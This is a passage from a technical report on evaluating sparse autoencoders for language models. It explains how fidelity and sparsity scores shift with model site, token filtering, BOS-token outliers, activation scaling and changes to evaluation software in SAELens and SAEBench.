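| Loss recovered | The original loss and a baseline run | The absolute size of the damage |
| Delta loss | The original loss | A scale; changes among the wrong tokens |
| KL divergence | The original model's full predictions | Whether a change helped or hurt, and whether it matters |
| Equivalent compute | Losses of similar models at several compute budgets | Changes among the wrong tokens |

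### Why the site in the model matters

Residual-stream SAEs tend to have higher delta loss than SAEs on the output of a single MLP or attention component. Lieberum and colleagues add that one component's output is typically a small fraction of the residual stream, so ablating the residual stream also damages the model far more than ablating one component.

The site therefore affects both the numerator and the denominator of the loss-recovered fraction, and the two measures can disagree about which SAE is better. The residual-stream SAE in the example has a delta loss of 0.2 and a score of 97.8%. Suppose that zero-ablating an MLP output in the same model raises the loss only from 3.0 to 3.3, and that an SAE there raises it by 0.05. The MLP SAE adds a quarter as much loss as the residual-stream SAE but scores only 83.3%. Neither measure compares sites fairly, because delta loss favours sites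 where ablation raises the loss only slightly, while loss recovered favours sites where ablation raises it a lot.

The same site name can also refer to different activations. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs work on the outputs of the attention heads before the layer's final linear transformation, but "attention output" in another paper could mean the vector after that transformation. Gemma Scope's MLP SAEs work on MLP outputs after a normalisation step.

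### Settings that move the loss

An evaluator has to decide separately which token positions get SAE reconstructions and which count toward the average loss. Lieberum and colleagues exclude special tokens when they aggregate their results, but the code could still replace the activation at a BOS token with a reconstruction. Since later tokens draw information from that position, a bad reconstruction there can raise their loss even if the BOS position is left out of the average. The baseline run should follow the same replacement rule as the SAE run. If the baseline zeroes the BOS activation and the SAE run leaves it unchanged, the baseline looks worse than it should and the SAE looks better.

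Delta loss avoids the baseline problem, but it is more sensitive than loss recovered to which positions the code averages over. If a quarter of the positions are padding, and their loss is the same in all three runs, counting them lowers delta loss from 0.20 to 0.15. Loss recovered doesn't change, because the padding shrinks its numerator and denominator by the same factor.

Sequence length changes the mix of token positions in an evaluation. Gao and colleagues use sequences of only 64 tokens, half as long as those in SAEBench. Lieberum and colleagues measured squared reconstruction error at each position for middle-layer SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. The error rose rapidly from near zero over the first few tokens, then levelled off after about 100 tokens for attention SAEs and more gradually for residual-stream SAEs. For MLP SAEs, it peaked around the tenth token and then declined slightly. Delta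 loss also seemed slightly lower at the start, but it was too noisy for a firm conclusion. Short sequences therefore probably make an SAE score slightly better, especially on the residual stream.

Delta loss also depends on the evaluation text. On subsets of the Pile, a large public text collection, the Gemma Scope SAEs had the lowest delta loss on formulaic mathematics problems and the highest on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. Lieberum and colleagues suspect this is because the SAEs were trained mostly on English text. An evaluator who switches from a mixed collection to English web pages might therefore measure a lower delta loss for the same SAE.

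Numerical precision seems to make little difference to results unless a calculation overflows. Lieberum and colleagues computed their curves in both 32-bit numbers and bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and found a negligible difference. Another 16-bit format, float16, can't represent numbers above 65,504, whereas bfloat16 covers roughly the same range as 32-bit numbers but with fewer digits. When Delisle and Tan removed the contributions of 50 important latents at once from Qwen-2.5-7B, the calculation overflowed in float16 and they had to repeat it in bfloat16.

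Chaudhry and colleagues replace non-finite model outputs with finite ones before they compute KL divergence. This stops one bad value from ruining the average, but unless the code counts the replacements, it could also hide an overflow that would otherwise crash the run or print an invalid number.

### Which latents count as active

L0 has competing definitions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues count every latent with a value above zero, while Chaudhry and colleagues count only latents whose absolute value exceeds a small constant ε.

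The two rules agree for some designs, such as JumpReLU SAEs, which already zero everything below their learned thresholds, so an ε far below those thresholds removes nothing more. A ReLU SAE has no such cutoff and can have many weakly active latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn that L0 is "quite sensitive to noise" for this reason. They also concede that pruning these latents after training could close part of the gap between ReLU SAEs and their own Gated SAEs, since the latents raise L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction.

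Pruning sets the weak latents to zero before the decoder runs, so L0 and the fidelity score describe the same reconstruction. If the code only leaves them out of the L0 count, they still contribute to the reconstruction and therefore affect the fidelity score. The discrepancy should be negligible when ε is tiny and meant to catch rounding errors. But if ε is larger, a ReLU SAE with 60 active latents per token, 15 of them weak, would have a reported L0 of 45 and a fidelity score computed with all 60.

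L0 is also an average over tokens, so it depends on which tokens the code includes. For example, an SAE might have 50 active latents on each ordinary token and 2,000 on the BOS token. Counting the BOS token would raise its L0 from 50 to 65 in 128-token sequences, but only to 52 in 1,024-token sequences. The L0 of a TopK SAE would not change, because it keeps the same number of latents on every token. A change in token filtering can thus change one design's L0 but not another's, which makes this drift more dangerous than an error that affects all SAEs equally.

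Even TopK doesn't guarantee its nominal L0. Chaudhry and colleagues report an L0 of 127.8 for a TopK SAE with a target of 128 on Llama 3.1 8B. One possible cause is that fewer than 128 latents sometimes have positive values. Gao and colleagues, who zero any negative values among the *K* largest, found that the *K* largest values were almost always positive.

### When sparsity changes after training

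BatchTopK SAEs select latents differently during training and in use. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a training rule that keeps the largest *n* × *k* latent values in a batch of *n* tokens, so L0 averages *k*. This makes each token's latents depend on the rest of the batch, which would be awkward in use. After training, the SAE instead keeps every value above a fixed threshold, calculated by taking the smallest value kept in each batch and averaging over many batches.

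Luo and colleagues, who train all their SAEs this way, call the thresholded form equivalent. It should be close on text like the training data. On other text, more or fewer values may clear the threshold, which would move L0 away from *k*. The *k* in an SAE's name is therefore a training setting, and the SAE's L0 has to be measured on the evaluation text. The threshold can't replace that measurement, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it falls as L0 rises in BatchTopK SAEs, as one would expect, but rises with L0 in JumpReLU SAEs.

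An evaluator can also change L0 on purpose. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) took TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained at *k* = 32, 64 and 128 and ran each at many L0 values, producing a curve for each SAE. The BatchTopK SAEs' reconstructions kept improving as L0 rose from 128 to 512, well beyond their training sparsity. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the encoder with a search algorithm that picks a set number of latents for each activation. When the algorithm picked 10 latents, a dictionary from an SAE trained at an L0 of about 100 did better than one trained at about 10. "L0" in a results table could therefore refer to the training target, the sparsity the SAE reached in training, or the sparsity at which it was later run.

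### How a shift in L0 can look like progress

Suppose an existing design has a delta loss of 10 divided by its L0: 0.40 at an L0 of 25, 0.20 at 50 and 0.10 at 100. A supposedly new design is no better. One of its SAEs has 60 active latents per token and a delta loss of 0.167, which is on the old curve. Whether the new design appears better depends on where the evaluator plots this SAE.

| L0 on the plot | Delta loss of the new SAE | Old curve at that L0 | Apparent reduction in damage |
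|---|---|---|---|
| 60, the measured value | 0.167 | 0.167 | None |
| 50, the *k* from BatchTopK training | 0.167 | 0.200 | 17% |
| 45, if the count skips 15 weak latents | 0.167 | 0.222 | 25% |

In the last two rows, the point moves sideways off the curve, although the SAE and its delta loss are unchanged. Moving along the curve can also mislead. If the evaluator lowers the threshold until 80 latents are active, delta loss falls to 0.125. On a plot, that point correctly sits on the old curve, but a table that lists only delta loss would show a 25% improvement.

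Errors of this size would not fully explain the twofold reduction in latents that Rajamanoharan and colleagues report for Gated SAEs, but they could change the ranking of designs with closer scores. Karvonen and colleagues found clear gaps between designs at L0 values below 100, but most designs performed about the same between 100 and 500. The choice of fidelity measure can also change the ranking. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU but caused a smaller increase in loss only at *k* = 16.

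Designs that control sparsity through a penalty can't hit a chosen L0 precisely, so comparing them with other designs at exactly the same L0 requires interpolation. Gao and colleagues draw straight lines between measured points on logarithmic axes. On the hypothetical curve above, with measurements at 25 and 100, this method gives the correct delta loss of 0.20 at an L0 of 50. A straight line on ordinary axes gives 0.30, so a TopK SAE that only matched the old design at 50 would appear to have a third less delta loss.

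## Which tokens are counted and how activations are scaled

Many scores depend on which tokens the code counts, because the activation at the start of a sequence is unusually large. Scores can also depend on whether the code rescales the activations first.

### Why the first token is an outlier

Attention layers let each token draw information from itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the consequences in Llama and Qwen models. For most tokens, an attention layer outputs a mixture that depends on the text. For the first token, it only multiplies the input by a fixed matrix, which pushes nearly any token in that position toward the same direction. One or two early feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, strongly amplify this direction and write huge values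 into a few entries of the token's residual stream vector. Later layers add their outputs to this vector, so the huge values persist until blocks near the end of the model cancel them.

In the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, at least 98.4% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced an outlier when they came first in the text. Periods and newlines can also produce one later in the text, because some early attention heads make these tokens attend mostly to themselves.

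Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* by forcing the 16th token to attend only to itself. An outlier activation appeared there in all five models, though it was weaker in Mistral 7B. They also swapped the BOS token with the 16th token and counted the attention heads that gave each position more than 30% of their attention on average, a pattern that usually accompanies an outlier activation. In Llama 2 7B, 92% of heads still passed this threshold for the first position and 76% for the relocated BOS token. In Mistral 7B, the figures were 17% and 64%, so that model depends more on the BOS token itself.

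Training probably explains part of this difference. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that a model trained with BOS always at the start of the input stops concentrating its attention on the first token when BOS is missing. A model trained without BOS concentrates its attention on whatever token comes first. Adding or omitting BOS can therefore change the other tokens' activations, even if the code excludes BOS from the score.

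### Which tokens to drop

Lieberum et al. and Karvonen et al. exclude BOS, end-of-text and padding tokens from their scores. Karvonen et al. mask them because some SAEs, including Gemma Scope, were never trained on them.

Some filters exclude more tokens. For SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum's team also skipped the tokens that introduce the user's message, which have very large activations and are the same in every document. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) keeps only tokens after position 200 in sequences of 1,024, discarding about a fifth of the text, because earlier tokens are easier to reconstruct.

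"Drop the BOS token" and "drop the first position" can give very different results, even though they sound like the same rule. Delisle and Tan measured the share of activation variance along a single direction, using sequences of up to 128 tokens. A share near 100% usually means that a few outliers dominate.

| Model | All tokens | Without position 0 | Also without special tokens | No BOS added, all tokens | No BOS added, without position 0 |
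|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% | – | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% | 8.8% | 8.7% |

Dropping the first position is enough to remove the outliers in GPT-2 but does almost nothing for Qwen, which must have outliers at other positions. For Llama, it works only if the code adds a BOS token. Gemma has hardly any outliers without a BOS token, as expected of a model that relies on that token.

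For Gemma with BOS, dropping position 0 should have removed the BOS token, but it didn't change the share at all with sequences of up to 512 tokens. The most likely explanation is that the code padded shorter sequences at the front. Position 0 in those sequences would then hold padding, which the measurement already excluded, and the BOS token would come later. A filter that looks for the BOS token itself avoids this mistake, but it would not be enough for Qwen.

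### One outlier among 512 tokens

In Noël's Gemma Scope example, where counting position 0 moved the explained variance from 0.863 to −3.5, the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction was 0.44 at that position and about 0.93 elsewhere. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.)

A score of −3.5 seems extreme for one token per sequence, but simple arithmetic can reproduce it. Noël used sequences of 512 tokens. Suppose that 511 of them have a squared distance of 1 from the mean and a squared reconstruction error of 0.137, which gives an explained variance of 0.863. Let the first token be 100 times as far from the mean, so that its squared distance is 10,000, and ignore the slight shift it causes in the mean. If *e*<sub>0</sub> is its squared error, the pooled formula (formula A) gives

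$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{511 \times 0.137 + e_0}{511 + 10{,}000}$$

The score is negative only if the SAE's total error exceeds the total squared distance from the mean, which is the error from guessing the mean for every token. The SAE does much better than that on the 511 ordinary tokens, so the whole deficit must come from the first token. A score of −3.5 requires a first-token error *e*<sub>0</sub> of about 47,200, or 4.7 times the error from guessing the mean there. A larger outlier would lower this ratio, but never below 4.5.

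Pointing in the wrong direction isn't enough to produce such an error. If the mean is close to zero compared with the outlier, and the reconstruction is *r* times as long as the activation, a cosine of 0.44 gives

$$\frac{e_0}{v_0} = 1 + r^2 - 0.88\,r$$

where *v*<sub>0</sub> is the first token's squared distance from the mean. The ratio stays below 1 as long as *r* is below 0.88, so a short reconstruction would still beat the mean. Reaching 4.7 takes an *r* of about 2.4. On these assumptions, the SAE's output at the first position is more than twice as long as the activation it should reproduce. That is plausible for an SAE that never trained on BOS tokens, since an enormous input can push many latents over their thresholds at once.

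The formula determines how much this one token matters. Formula B, which averages the per-token ratios, gives it 1/512 of the weight.

| Treatment of the first token | Explained variance, pooled | Explained variance, per-token average |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped from the count | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| Counted, perfect reconstruction | 0.993 | 0.863 |
| Counted, reconstruction equals the mean | 0.042 | 0.861 |
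| Counted, error 4.7 times that of the mean | −3.5 | 0.854 |

The pooled score depends almost entirely on the first token, which few people want to interpret, and it can rise or fall. The per-token average (formula B) barely changes, which is an advantage, but a complete failure at the first position could therefore go unnoticed.

Noël recommends dropping special tokens before computing any pooled statistic, and having the code check that explained variance has the expected value. A negative score is easy to notice, but the result in the second row of the table would look like it came from an unusually good SAE.

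### Measured effects of a mismatched filter

Delisle and Tan trained one set of SAEs on all tokens and another without outliers, which they defined as activations whose norm after centring was more than ten times the median. They then scored both sets with and without the outliers. The last column below gives the language model's loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace the original activations, outliers included.

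| Model | SAE trained on | FVU, all tokens | FVU, without outliers | Model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | All tokens | 0.0043 | 0.0944 | 4.11 |
| GPT-2 | Tokens without outliers | 3.53 | 0.0930 | 5.32 |
| Gemma 2 2B | All tokens | 0.044 | 0.174 | 3.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Tokens without outliers | 6.44 | 0.172 | 3.77 |

SAEs that never trained on the outliers do very slightly better than SAEs that did, as long as the evaluation excludes the outliers. If it includes them, the SAEs that never trained on them have an FVU about 800 times as high as the others' in GPT-2 and almost 150 times as high in Gemma.

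The filter also matters for an SAE that handles outliers well. The GPT-2 SAE trained on all tokens has an explained variance of 99.6% under one filter and 90.6% under the other. If one paper reported the first figure and another reported 90.7% for the SAE trained without outliers, readers would see a nine-point gap between two SAEs that do almost equally well on ordinary tokens.

Simply filtering out the outliers is a problem because a bad reconstruction at the first position also raises the loss on later tokens. The loss column shows that the loss was 1.2 higher in GPT-2 and 0.7 higher in Gemma with SAEs trained without the outliers than with SAEs trained on all tokens. A filtered FVU is a fair score for an SAE that will only process ordinary tokens, but if its reconstructions are put back into the model, the excluded tokens should keep their original activations.

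The mismatch can also occur with released SAEs. The developers of Qwen Scope, a public collection for Qwen models, removed activations with extremely large norms from the training data but didn't specify the cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried several. At layer 7, an SAE with 50 active latents had an FVU of 1.02 on all tokens, slightly worse than predicting the mean. Removing the 0.8% of activations with the largest norms lowered the FVU to 0.24. This 0.8% is about one token per 128-token sequence, as expected if most of the outliers were first tokens.

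At layer 18, removing the outliers raised the FVU from 0.225 to 0.329, so the outliers had made the SAE look better there. Removing them also reversed a ranking at layer 7, where an SAE with 100 active latents had a higher FVU than the one with 50 on all tokens (1.10 against 1.02) but a lower FVU without the outliers (0.21 against 0.24).

At these two layers, cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length all removed the same tokens. But at layer 30, a cutoff of 20 times the median removed nothing and left the FVU at 0.074, while a cutoff of 5 times the median raised it to 0.284. A paper that reports "we removed high-norm tokens" without giving the cutoff could have used either one.

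Sequence length can have a similar effect, because first tokens make up a smaller share of longer sequences. Delisle and Tan scored one released Pythia-160M SAE on about 100,000 tokens at a time. Its FVU was 0.024 with 128-token sequences, 0.063 with 512-token sequences and 0.119 with 2,049-token sequences. Dropping the first position raised the FVU to 0.040 at 128 tokens and 0.086 at 512. The error outside the dominant direction stayed between 0.178 and 0.203 throughout, so the SAE reconstructed the rest of the activation about equally well even when its FVU was five times higher.

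Outliers also occur in image models, at certain image patches. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) gives separate scores for all tokens and for outliers alone. Outliers had the lower FVU in all twelve models, and they used fewer latents. In one version of DINOv2, FVU was 0.039 overall and 0.001 on outliers, while L0 was 29 overall and 7 on outliers. Including outliers in the score therefore makes these SAEs look more accurate and sparser. Reporting the two groups separately takes one extra column and lets readers see this effect.

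### What rescaling does to each score

Activation lengths can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. Lieberum and colleagues divide every activation at a site by one constant, chosen to make the average squared length 1, so that the same training settings work across layers and sites. Other teams use a constant that makes the average length √*n*, where *n* is the number of entries. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs instead rescale each token's activation vector separately, by subtracting the average of its entries and dividing by the length of the result. Many SAEs use no scaling.

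Mean squared error depends on this choice because it grows with the square of the activations' size. For Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, two equally good SAEs would have errors that differ by a factor of about 2,300 under the two constants above. Averaging the squared error over the entries instead of summing it introduces another factor of 2,304. A mean squared error is therefore hard to interpret unless the variance of the activations is also reported.

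Suppose an SAE reconstructs four activations, (100, 0), (−100, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Its reconstructions are off by a distance of 10 for each of the two long activations and 0.5 for each of the two short ones. The table compares three ways of computing the scores.

| Score | Original scale | Everything doubled | Each token rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 50.1 | 200.5 | 0.13 |
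| FVU, pooled | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.13 |
| Length of error ÷ length of activation, averaged | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Doubling both the activations and their reconstructions quadruples the mean squared error but leaves the FVU unchanged, because the numerator and the denominator grow by the same factor. Cosine similarity and all the versions of explained variance discussed earlier don't change either. L0 stays the same if the encoder still receives the inputs it expects. Delta loss and loss recovered stay the same if the code restores the original scale before it puts the reconstruction back into the model.

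Rescaling each token separately changes the pooled FVU by a factor of 13 in this example. The long activations no longer dominate, so the poor reconstruction of the short ones counts fully. Even formula B can change a little, because the rescaled activations have a different mean. The ratio in the last row doesn't change, because it compares each error only with its own activation. Cosine similarity doesn't change either, unless the code subtracts something from the activations before rescaling them.

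When an SAE uses per-token scaling, the evaluator can compute the score before or after undoing the scaling. Delisle and Tan did both for one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. In the original space, the FVU outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the total FVU, so the total mostly reflected how well the SAE had handled the outliers. In the rescaled space, the ratio was 1.03. Both ratios are valid, so a paper has to specify which space its FVU was computed in.

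"Normalized error" can refer to different quantities. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports a normalized mean squared error of 0.129 on activations that were centred and rescaled to length 1. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) uses almost the same name for the length of the error divided by the length of the activation, without squaring either. An error of 0.36 on that scale corresponds to a squared error of about 0.13, so a reader comparing 0.36 with 0.129 could see a large difference where there was none.

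When Delisle and Tan compare scaling methods, they undo the scaling before computing any score. This puts every method in the same space, but the comparison still depends on the choice of score. Whitening, which evens out the variance across directions before training, raised the total FVU in Qwen 2.5 7B to 2.4 times that of a standard SAE but reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 39%.

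### Scaling factors inside the SAE

Folding the scaling constant into the Gemma Scope weights took only a few changes. During training, the SAE received **x**/*C*, where **x** is the raw activation and *C* is the constant, and the code multiplied its output by *C*. Afterwards, Lieberum and colleagues replaced the offsets and the thresholds *θ* with

$$\mathbf{b}'_{\text{enc}} = C\,\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}} - C\,W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathbf{b}'_{\text{dec}} = C\,\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \theta' = C\,\theta$$

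and left both matrices alone. (The second term of the new encoder offset is there because the SAE subtracted the decoder offset from its input during training.) Every value that the encoder compares with a threshold is now *C* times as large, and so is the threshold. The same latents fire, and the reconstruction is identical. Only the latents' activation values are different, by a factor of *C*. L0 is therefore unaffected if it counts values above zero, but a count that ignores values below a fixed cutoff could change.

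Someone who doesn't know about the folding might divide the activations by *C* again. Suppose *C* is 100, a latent's threshold is 200, and a raw activation gives that latent a value of 500. The latent should fire, but the second division reduces its value to about 5 if its offset is small, so it stays silent. The opposite mistake is to pass raw activations to an SAE that still expects scaled ones. The values are then about 100 times too large, and latents fire when they should be silent.

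With a JumpReLU SAE, a scaling mistake of this size would immediately produce an absurd L0. The mistake is harder to notice with a TopK SAE, which keeps *K* latents whatever the scale. If all its offsets were zero, the reconstruction would scale with the input and the FVU would not change. Real SAEs have offsets, which become negligible when the input is too large and dominant when it is too small, so the FVU would get worse while L0 still looked normal.

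Smaller mismatches are harder to notice. Lieberum and colleagues tested one when they applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to its chat version. Rescaling the chat model's activations to the average length of the base model's lowered the L0 of individual SAEs but made the curve of FVU against L0 very slightly worse. Someone who looked only at L0 might have mistaken the change for an improvement.

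### Changes to the language model's weights

The software that loads the language model can also alter activations before an SAE receives them. Before each MLP, Gemma 2 rescales the activation vector to a standard length and multiplies every entry by its own learned factor, called a gain. Libraries such as TransformerLens can fold these gains into the MLP's first weight matrix. The model's predictions stay the same, but the vector that enters the MLP no longer includes the gains.

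This matters for the transcoders that Lieberum and colleagues released. Transcoders are related to SAEs, but they predict an MLP's output from its input. Lieberum and colleagues trained theirs with the gains folded in, and the loading code they provide turns that option on. If a user leaves it off, each entry of the transcoder's input is off by a different factor, so no single scaling constant can correct it.

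TransformerLens can also centre the weights that write to the residual stream, so that the entries of each residual stream vector average zero. This doesn't change the predictions of models like GPT-2, whose normalisation step subtracts that average anyway, but an SAE trained on GPT-2's uncentred residual stream could score differently on the centred one. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs should be unaffected, since they subtract the average themselves. Gemma's normalisation doesn't subtract the average, so Lieberum's team switched the option off.

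Neither change affects the language model's own loss, so checking that loss can't reveal them. Comparing the SAE's explained variance and L0 with the values its developers published is a better check, provided the evaluator uses the same text, token filter and formula.

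## What the records of evaluation software show

Developers keep changing evaluation code, and the main libraries record those changes publicly. A release note or a commit (a logged edit to the code) is good evidence that the code changed and when, but it almost never includes scores from before and after, so it can't show how much the change would alter published scores. To find out, someone would need to know which version a paper used and whether its settings used the changed code, and then score the same SAE with both versions.

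Authors' corrections can be more exact than the software records because they concern a particular result. Heimersheim logged each clustering score with and without the missing mean subtraction, which showed that the error changed explained variance by 3 to 8 points. The software records contain very few such comparisons.

### Early changes to SAELens

Safety CLI, a security service for Python packages, keeps a copy of the older SAELens changelog, where most entries are only a few words long. One is "Make prepend BOS optional: Default True". The word "optional" suggests that the code had always added a BOS token to every sequence and that users could now switch this off. If so, default scores stayed the same, and only users who switched the option off got different ones. The entry could also mean that SAELens started adding the token with this change, so someone would have to compare the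 code before and after it to be sure.

The same part of the changelog lists a fix to evaluations of SAEs on attention outputs. The entry doesn't describe the symptom, so it's unclear whether the evaluation crashed without producing a score or returned a wrong score that somebody might have published.

The fix to the mean squared error is even harder to interpret. In Safety CLI's copy, "fix mse calculation" is one line in a large change to the training code that also added a schedule for the sparsity penalty, a limit on gradient size, a provisional option to normalise activations and new starting values for the weights. It is unclear from that line what was wrong, or whether the calculation was used for training, evaluation or both.

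An error in this calculation can affect the SAE as well as its score, because training minimises

$$L = \text{MSE} + \lambda S$$

where *S* is the sparsity penalty and λ is its weight. Suppose, hypothetically, that the old code averaged the squared error over the 768 entries of a GPT-2 activation and the new code added them up. The reported error of an existing SAE would rise 768-fold. Dividing the new loss by 768 gives the old error plus (λ/768)*S*, so anyone who trained a new SAE with the same λ would in effect be using a penalty 768 times weaker. The new SAE would have many more active latents, and its error would be on a different scale from the old one's.

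The faulty calculation may also never have reached a release, in which case the fix affected nobody. Developers often combine weeks of work into one entry, including corrections to mistakes they made along the way. Another line in the same entry begins with "broken!", which is clearly a note about work in progress.

A later entry has a different problem in that its title doesn't show what it changed. According to Safety CLI's copy, a change that added support for OthelloGPT, a model that plays the board game Othello, also let users restrict which token positions the code uses and stored that choice in the SAE's configuration. It also changed what happens when a user asks for sequences shorter than those in an already tokenized dataset, and added a warning for this case. Token positions and sequence length can both change an SAE's scores, but someone searching the titles for evaluation changes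 would probably skip this entry.

### SAELens version 6

Version 6.0.0 of SAELens came out on 14 July 2025, according to piwheels' *sae-lens*, a Python package index page. Decode Research's *SAELens*, the documentation, announces changes to how the library trains and loads SAEs. A change to training affects only SAEs trained afterwards, but a change to loading can affect existing ones, because a mistake in converting a saved file into a working SAE produces a different SAE.

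The release notes from autumn 2025 contain examples of both kinds, along with changes to evaluation. The last column below is an inference from the descriptions.

| Release | Date | Change | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.12.3 | 26 September | Fixes the conversion of older TopK SAEs on loading | Scores of TopK SAEs saved by older versions |
| 6.13.1 | 8 October | Makes the BOS option work when texts are not joined | Scores from runs with this combination of settings |
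| 6.14.0 | 10 October | Rescales the decoder of TopK SAEs during training | Newly trained TopK SAEs |
| 6.14.1 | 10 October | Corrects where the example notebooks look up the BOS setting | Scores from code copied out of the notebooks |
| 6.14.2 | 10 October | Changes the defaults of `run_evals()` to match the command line | Scores from calls to the function with default settings |
| 6.16.3 | 18 October | Brings the Matryoshka code into line with another library, dictionary_learning | Newly trained Matryoshka SAEs |

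The conversion fix in 6.12.3 doesn't fit clearly into either category. If the faulty conversion ran without an error message, a researcher who scored the same file before and after the update would get two different results, even though neither the file nor the scoring formula had changed. This would be metric drift, because loading is part of the evaluation pipeline, but comparing the two versions' scoring code would not reveal it.

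SAELens normally joins texts before cutting them into sequences. The BOS fix in version 6.13.1 applies only to runs in which the user turned this joining off, so most scores should be unaffected. For the others, the size of the effect would depend on the language model. Gemma 2 2B has hardly any outlier activations without a BOS token, so adding the token could change a pooled explained variance a lot if the score includes that token's position.

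Two days later, Decode Research corrected the example notebooks, which had been looking for the BOS setting in the wrong part of the SAE's configuration. Users would have noticed an error immediately, but if the lookup fell back on a default, they could have evaluated an SAE without a BOS token when it was trained with one, or the reverse. The correction also didn't change any code that people had already copied from the notebooks.

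According to the entry for 6.14.2, the developers changed the Python function's defaults to match the terminal command's. The release may therefore have changed scores for anyone who called the function without specifying every setting, but it should not have affected anyone who always used the command. The entry doesn't list which defaults differed.

The Matryoshka entry concerns the SAEs themselves. Decode Research's SAELens 6.15.0, released on 13 October, added support for training Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs, and the developers revised the implementation five days later. Two SAEs trained with identical settings on 14 and 19 October could therefore differ because the library had changed. If their scores differed too, the scores might be correctly measuring a difference between the SAEs.

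Another entry from 18 October records that release 6.16.2 improved how BatchTopK SAEs handle inputs with three or more dimensions. During training, a BatchTopK SAE keeps *n* × *k* latent values for *n* tokens. With *k* = 50 and a three-dimensional input of 32 sequences of 128 tokens each, it should keep 204,800 values. If the code counted sequences instead of tokens, it would keep 1,600, and L0 would be about 0.4. The entry doesn't specify whether the error was of this kind. The change probably has little effect on finished SAEs, which use a fixed threshold instead of counting.

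### Why a version number or a date is not enough

SAELens raises the last part of its version number for fixes and the middle part for new features. Releases 6.13.1 and 6.14.2 raised only the last part, although both could change scores. The version number reflects how the developers classify a code change, so a new feature that doesn't affect existing scores, such as support for loading another team's SAEs, raises it more than a change to the evaluation defaults does.

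Dates are also a poor guide to the version someone used. Between 4 and 28 October 2025, the SAELens developers published fifteen releases, three of them on 10 October. Releases of versions 5 and 6 overlapped too. According to piwheels, two version 5 releases and a pre-release of 6.0.0 appeared on 28 May 2025, and version 5.11.0 came out two days before 6.0.0. Work described as using SAELens "in July 2025" could have used either major version, and a researcher may not have updated the library for months.

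The explained-variance formula is a case where the exact version matters. Heimersheim, who had contacted the SAEBench authors about their formula, expected that any change in SAEBench would probably happen in SAELens too. If developers replace the formula but keep its name, results from before and after the change will have the same label for different quantities. Keeping the old formula under another name would at least let researchers compute both and compare a new SAE with old scores.

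The release notes from 8 September to 28 October 2025 list no change to explained variance. If the notes are complete, updating from 6.11.1 to 6.20.1 would not have changed the formula. But they don't specify which formula was in use during those weeks, so anyone reading a score from that period would have to check the code of the version that produced it.

### SAEBench between the beta and version 1.0

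Karvonen and colleagues released the beta of SAEBench on 10 December 2024 and version 1.0 in March 2025. They then updated their original blog post to say that further evaluations "qualitatively alter some of our earlier findings". In the most striking change, ReLU SAEs went from showing less feature absorption than other designs to showing the most.

Karvonen and colleagues trace this to retrained SAEs and dead latents, not to the scoring code, though it looks like a good example of metric drift. They had trained the beta's ReLU SAEs with Anthropic's original recipe from *Towards Monosemanticity* and the new ones with a later Anthropic recipe.

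Dead latents are a plausible explanation for the ReLU SAEs' advantage on absorption in the beta. Suppose one latent represents "starts with S" and another represents the word "short". Whenever "short" appears, the "starts with S" latent is redundant, so the SAE can become sparser by having the "short" latent represent both features. A dead latent never activates, so it can't absorb another feature in this way. An SAE with many dead latents therefore acts like one with a smaller dictionary, and in the beta, absorption got worse as dictionaries grew. If so, the beta's absorption scores were correct, but it was a mistake to credit the ReLU design with an advantage that came from a training failure.

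However, the team changed many things between the two releases, so the published scores alone can't confirm this.

| | Beta, December 2024 | Version 1.0, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B | Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B |
| Training recipe for ReLU SAEs | Anthropic's original recipe | Anthropic's later recipe |
| Matryoshka SAEs | Not included | Included |
| Training settings | Earlier settings | Standardized across designs |
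| RAVEL evaluation | Not included | Included |
| Absorption in ReLU SAEs | Lower than in other designs | Highest |

The thresholds in the absorption test also differ between the blog post and the paper, which makes it hard to tell how much of a change in score comes from the code and how much from retraining. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a ReLU SAE's absorption score was 0.10 in the beta and 0.30 in version 1.0. Those two scores can't separate the effects, but scoring the old SAE with the new code would. If the result was 0.12, the code would account for 0.02 of the increase and retraining for the other 0.18. If it was 0.25, the code would account for most of the increase.

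Even this third score might not be enough, because a code change can affect the old and new SAEs differently. Scoring the new SAE with the old code would show whether this happened. This experiment may still be possible. The example command on the *SAE Bench* package page evaluates a Pythia-70M SAE, which appears to come from the older collection.

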